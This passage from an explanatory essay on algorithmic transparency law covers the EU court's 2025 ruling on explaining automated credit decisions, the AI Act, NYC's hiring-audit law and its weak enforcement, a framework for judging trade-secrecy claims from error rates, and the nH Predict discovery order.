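The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets a person who faces a fully automated decision with serious effects demand "meaningful information about the logic involved." The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule.

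The Court instead required the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would meet that standard. The Court added that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. It could be enough to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, as the line about Dana's income does. This may be the most practical way to comply when a model cannot be inspected.

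The ruling is less useful to someone who suspects that an explanation is false. The Austrian court had asked whether the customer was entitled to enough information to check the company's explanation. The Court referred her to her separate right to see her own data, including any credit profile the company had made of her, but did not give her a general right to test the explanation.

It also limited the use of trade secrecy. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides by weighing the company's interest against the customer's. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

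The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most credit scoring and hiring tools. Article 13 requires the provider to supply the organization using the system with instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. That would give Dana's lender much of what it needs to write the notice. Article 86 lets an affected person ask the organization for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right can apply when an employee makes the final decision using the system's output.

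These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it relies on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so people may have to wait until the new dates to use it.

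### What American law requires

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised lenders that this duty applies even if their models are too complex for them to identify the reasons. The Bureau can withdraw that guidance without changing the regulation.

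Regulation B would require Dana's lender to disclose something like the sentence about her income, but not the lines about the label, the data, the error rates or the tests.

New York City's Local Law 144 does almost the opposite, requiring public test results for automated hiring tools but not reasons for individual rejections. As Cen and Alur summarize, an employer may use such a tool only if someone has audited it for bias within the past year, the employer has published information about the audit, and candidates have received certain notices. The audit's main result is an impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75.

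### What happened under Local Law 144

The law took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked what 391 employers had published. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 percent).

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer judges whether its own tool does so. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call null compliance. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* adds that many employers lack data on applicants' race and gender, which makes an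 audit difficult even for an employer that wants one.

A later search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found more audits but still few employers. They collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, had one.

The city's enforcement did little to establish which employers were breaking the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the agency's complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide, the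 Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible noncompliance among 32 companies, while the agency had found one. A closer look might show that some of the 17 were not violations.

The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says that the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. As a result, applicants often do not know that a tool has screened them. This is a serious flaw in a system that relies on complaints, because applicants have the least basis for complaining about the employers who disclose least, while publishing a poor audit draws attention to an employer.

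According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the agency has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. To find employers that disclose nothing, the agency would have to look for them itself, for example by asking companies that sell hiring tools for lists of their customers.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools altogether, even without enforcement, which may be another effect of the law. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because those employers presumably returned to human screening, which the law does not require anyone to audit.

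Public registers of government algorithms have a similar weakness. New York City publishes an annual list of its agencies' tools under a separate law, Local Law 35, and a spokesperson told City & State New York (2026) that the March 2026 edition contained a record number. But agencies report their own tools, so a longer list could mean that they use more algorithms or that they report more of them. Nobody can tell how many are missing without an independent search, for instance through purchasing records. Listed entries also need checking. For example, the Dutch register and the journalists who investigated Amsterdam's welfare model give different dates for its live pilot.

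### Weak audits and false assurance

A published bias audit can also mislead people, because impact ratios don't measure whether a tool selects applicants who can do the job. Suppose an employer replaced its hiring tool with a lottery. With enough applicants, the lottery would select nearly equal shares of every group, so its impact ratios would be close to a perfect 1 and the employer could publish an excellent audit.

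The impact ratio is useful, but people may read more into it than it measures. Wright and colleagues avoid the law's term, "bias audit," because these audits measure one kind of bias against a narrow set of groups. If a tool rejected an applicant for a career gap during an illness, she would find nothing about disability in the report. Gerchick and colleagues note that even some auditors who have done these audits say they are not holistic evaluations of hiring tools.

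In nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found, the reported ratios were above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. These reports do not come from a random sample of employers, because an employer with a poor ratio has a reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law does not cover it. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, 30 get a ratio below 0.8, and 25 of those publish nothing. If all the others publish, 70 of the 75 public audits, or 93 percent, will show a ratio of at least 0.8, compared with 70 percent of all the audits.

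Cen and Alur also find it a problem that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two reports with the same title can therefore rest on very different amounts of evidence, and a reader who sees only a single ratio cannot tell whether it was calculated from 200 applicants or 20,000.

An audit report can avoid most of this by stating the question it answered, the model version, the number of cases, the uncertainty of the result, who chose the data, who paid the auditor, and what access the auditor had. It should also list important questions that nobody tested. One sentence in Dana's notice does this. An employer would probably rather publish only the ratio, so a regulator would have to require the rest.

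It is hard to know whether weak audits have misled many applicants, since few can have seen one. Such audits may do more harm among employers, who might buy a tool because its vendor advertises an audit.

### When secrecy has a good reason

Owners usually say they keep a classifier secret because applicants could game it if they knew how it worked, and competitors could copy it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both reasons can be true, but point out that an owner who had cut corners or built in a bias would give the same ones. They treat the owner as an agent who makes decisions on the public's behalf but may have different interests. A lender, for example, loses money when a borrower defaults, but when it wrongly refuses a good applicant, much of the harm falls on her. The lender may therefore put too little effort into avoiding wrongful refusals.

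They define gaming narrowly. Disclosure creates a serious risk of it only under four conditions:

- The classifier uses a measure that is only loosely connected to what matters.
- The disclosure concerns something applicants can change.
- Changing it is cheap enough to be worth their while.
- The change improves their result without making them more deserving of it.

Cofone and Strandburg illustrate this with a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it requires five years of volunteering at 10 hours a week, a pretender would need about 2,600 hours to qualify. If it accepts a single stint of 10 hours, almost anyone can fake devotion, but such a short stint is a poor measure of devotion even when nobody is faking. So a classifier that is easy to game usually makes many mistakes anyway. An exception is an accurate measure that is only accidentally linked to what matters,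 such as a gang's meeting place, which the gang can change once it learns that the police are watching.

Applicants can also use disclosure in ways that help everyone. Dana might learn that the lender requires an income of $2,600 a month and find a better job, which would make her a safer borrower, or she might learn that its records omit her second job and correct them. She would be gaming the classifier only if she invented a salary.

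Trade secrecy is meant to encourage innovation by letting inventors recover their costs before others copy their work. Cofone and Strandburg consider this a weak reason for secrecy when a public agency has paid a contractor to build a classifier, because the contract price already covers development. Even in a competitive market, secrecy can last too long, because rivals can buy a new machine and take it apart but cannot easily do the same with a classifier whose results are scattered among thousands of applicants. The public also needs to know how well a classifier works, or the market may reward the wrong inventions.

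To separate good claims from self-serving ones, Cofone and Strandburg start with two sets of figures that they think should be disclosed for every important system. The first is the share of each group that gets a favorable decision. The second is how often the system wrongly favors people in each group and how often it wrongly refuses them. These figures do not help applicants cheat or competitors copy the model.

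| Error profile | What it suggests about the owner | Strength of the case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors of either kind, in every group | Probably designed the system faithfully | Strongest for trade secrecy in a competitive market, usually weak for gaming |
| Many errors of both kinds | Probably invested too little, unless a rough first screening is enough | Weak on both grounds |
| A moderate number of errors, balanced and similar across groups | May have struck a reasonable balance between cost and quality | Possible on both grounds, but the owner has to argue it |
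| A moderate number of errors, mostly of one kind or worse for one group | May have put its own interest first, and should justify the pattern | Weak until the owner gives a good justification |

If the owner cannot justify a suspicious profile, it has to disclose more, in stages. Details that really could help cheats or competitors may go only to an independent auditor, an expert agency, or a court that orders the parties to keep them confidential. These intermediaries have interests of their own, so Cofone and Strandburg want lawmakers to consider how auditors are funded.

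Dana's lender shows how the test works. Suppose the full results on its 10,000 test loans were as follows:

| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 1,800 | 7,200 |
| Of these, refused by the model | 360 (20%) | 720 (10%) |
| Borrowers who did not repay | 400 | 600 |
| Of these, approved by the model | 120 (30%) | 180 (30%) |

The model is wrong for 22 percent of younger borrowers and 12 percent of older ones, and wrongful refusals account for the whole difference. The lender would have to explain this, and could not cite trade secrecy to avoid doing so. If it said that it had too few loans to young people for the model to learn from, it would have to show how many it had and what it would cost to collect more.

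The test separates owners less cleanly than the table suggests. In this example, 18 percent of the younger borrowers and 8 percent of the others failed to repay. Because of the base-rate conflict, an honest lender with a calibrated classifier will often produce a suspicious profile too. Cofone and Strandburg treat the profile only as a reason to ask for a justification, which limits the harm from false alarms, but regulators may have to ask nearly every owner for one.

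More seriously, an owner could pass the test because it measured errors against the wrong label. An owner that checked the hospital classifier against costs would have seen little sign of its racial bias, and might have claimed a place in the top row, where trade secrecy is strongest. Cofone and Strandburg want errors measured against the decision that would be right for society, but concede that owners often have only approximate data. So the test should require owners to disclose the label along with the error profile, and to explain how the label differs from the classifier's purpose.

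Some owners will say they do not know their classifiers' error rates. Cofone and Strandburg consider this a warning sign, because an organization that makes important decisions with a classifier should have measured how often it is wrong. A regulator could require owners to provide the error rates before anyone uses the system.

### What the nH Predict order disclosed

The lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long elderly patients will need care, is an example of disclosure forced on a tool's owner. The families of two deceased patients filed it in 2023, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The remaining claims are about contracts. UnitedHealth's insurance documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims, and the plaintiffs argue that the company broke this promise by letting the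 tool decide.

No court has yet decided whether that is true. The main claims in the case have different standing:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| The tool overrode physicians' decisions | The plaintiffs allege this |
| Roughly nine in ten appeals against its denials succeeded | The plaintiffs allege this |
| The company does not use the tool to decide coverage | The company maintains this |
| The company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the tool and the subsidiary behind it in 2019 | A US Senate investigation reported this in October 2024 |
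| Documents about the tool's design and oversight are relevant to the case | The court ruled this in March 2026 |

Even if the Senate's figure is right, it does not measure the effect of the tool alone, because the company brought in a new subsidiary to manage these claims at the same time. The plaintiffs say that fewer than 20 of every 10,000 denials were appealed, so we can't tell from the success rate of appeals how many of the other denials were wrong. Under Cofone and Strandburg's approach, the company would still have to respond to such a pattern, for example by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials.

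The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) lists what the company must hand over:

- Documents on how the tool works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgment
- The names of the people who designed, approved and introduced it
- The records and membership of the company's internal AI Review Board, as far as they concern the tool
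- Performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records of the staff who recommend what care patients should get
- Documents on any savings that the company expected on these claims when it bought the subsidiary
- Documents about government investigations into its use of AI on these claims

Much of this goes back to 2017, two years before the company says it started using the tool, so that the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. The judge refused to order the release of the tool's data, rules and source code, or the medical guidelines behind it. She was not persuaded that these were relevant to a claim that the company broke a promise about who makes decisions.

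The order does not rule on trade secrecy. The company mainly argued that the requests were irrelevant or too burdensome, and it had already agreed to produce many of the documents about the tool's development. A lawsuit about whether the forecasts were medically sound might justify access to the data and the rules, and the company might then claim these as trade secrets.

Disclosure through a lawsuit is also too slow for an elderly patient who has just lost coverage for a nursing facility and needs an answer within days. In May 2026, more than two years after the families sued, the *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave the company more time to produce the documents. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then reset later deadlines, including those for deciding whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of other patients. When the documents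 are produced, they go to the plaintiffs' lawyers, not directly to patients.

### Disclosing the process instead of the logic

The documents in the nH Predict order resemble the design records that Kroll, and Selbst and Barocas, want outsiders to examine. Such records help outsiders assess a classifier they cannot inspect because they describe choices that people made and can be questioned about.

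For the nH Predict plaintiffs, such records may be better evidence than the model itself. If the tool forecasts that a patient will need 17 days of care, its code might show how it arrived at 17, but not whether a doctor was free to allow 25. Staff training materials would be more likely to show that, as would a manager's complaint that an employee had departed from the forecast too often.

Process records are easier for a judge or journalist to read than a neural network. They can show that an owner knew about a problem, which no test of the classifier's outputs can do, or that nobody looked for one. Rotterdam's files, for example, contained bias tests that the city had never run.

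An owner can produce extensive documentation without having checked anything important. If regulators reward documents, companies will write more of them, and a review board can keep detailed minutes even if it approves every proposal. Process records are most convincing when they include decisions the owner had reason to avoid, such as delaying a launch or rejecting a model, and when an outsider can compare them with the classifier's results.

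Under the nH Predict order, the plaintiffs get the design documents but not the data or the rules, so they cannot run the tool on past patients and compare its forecasts with how long those patients took to recover. If the tool consistently underestimated the care needed by people who live alone, the design documents would reveal this only if someone at the company had checked for it.
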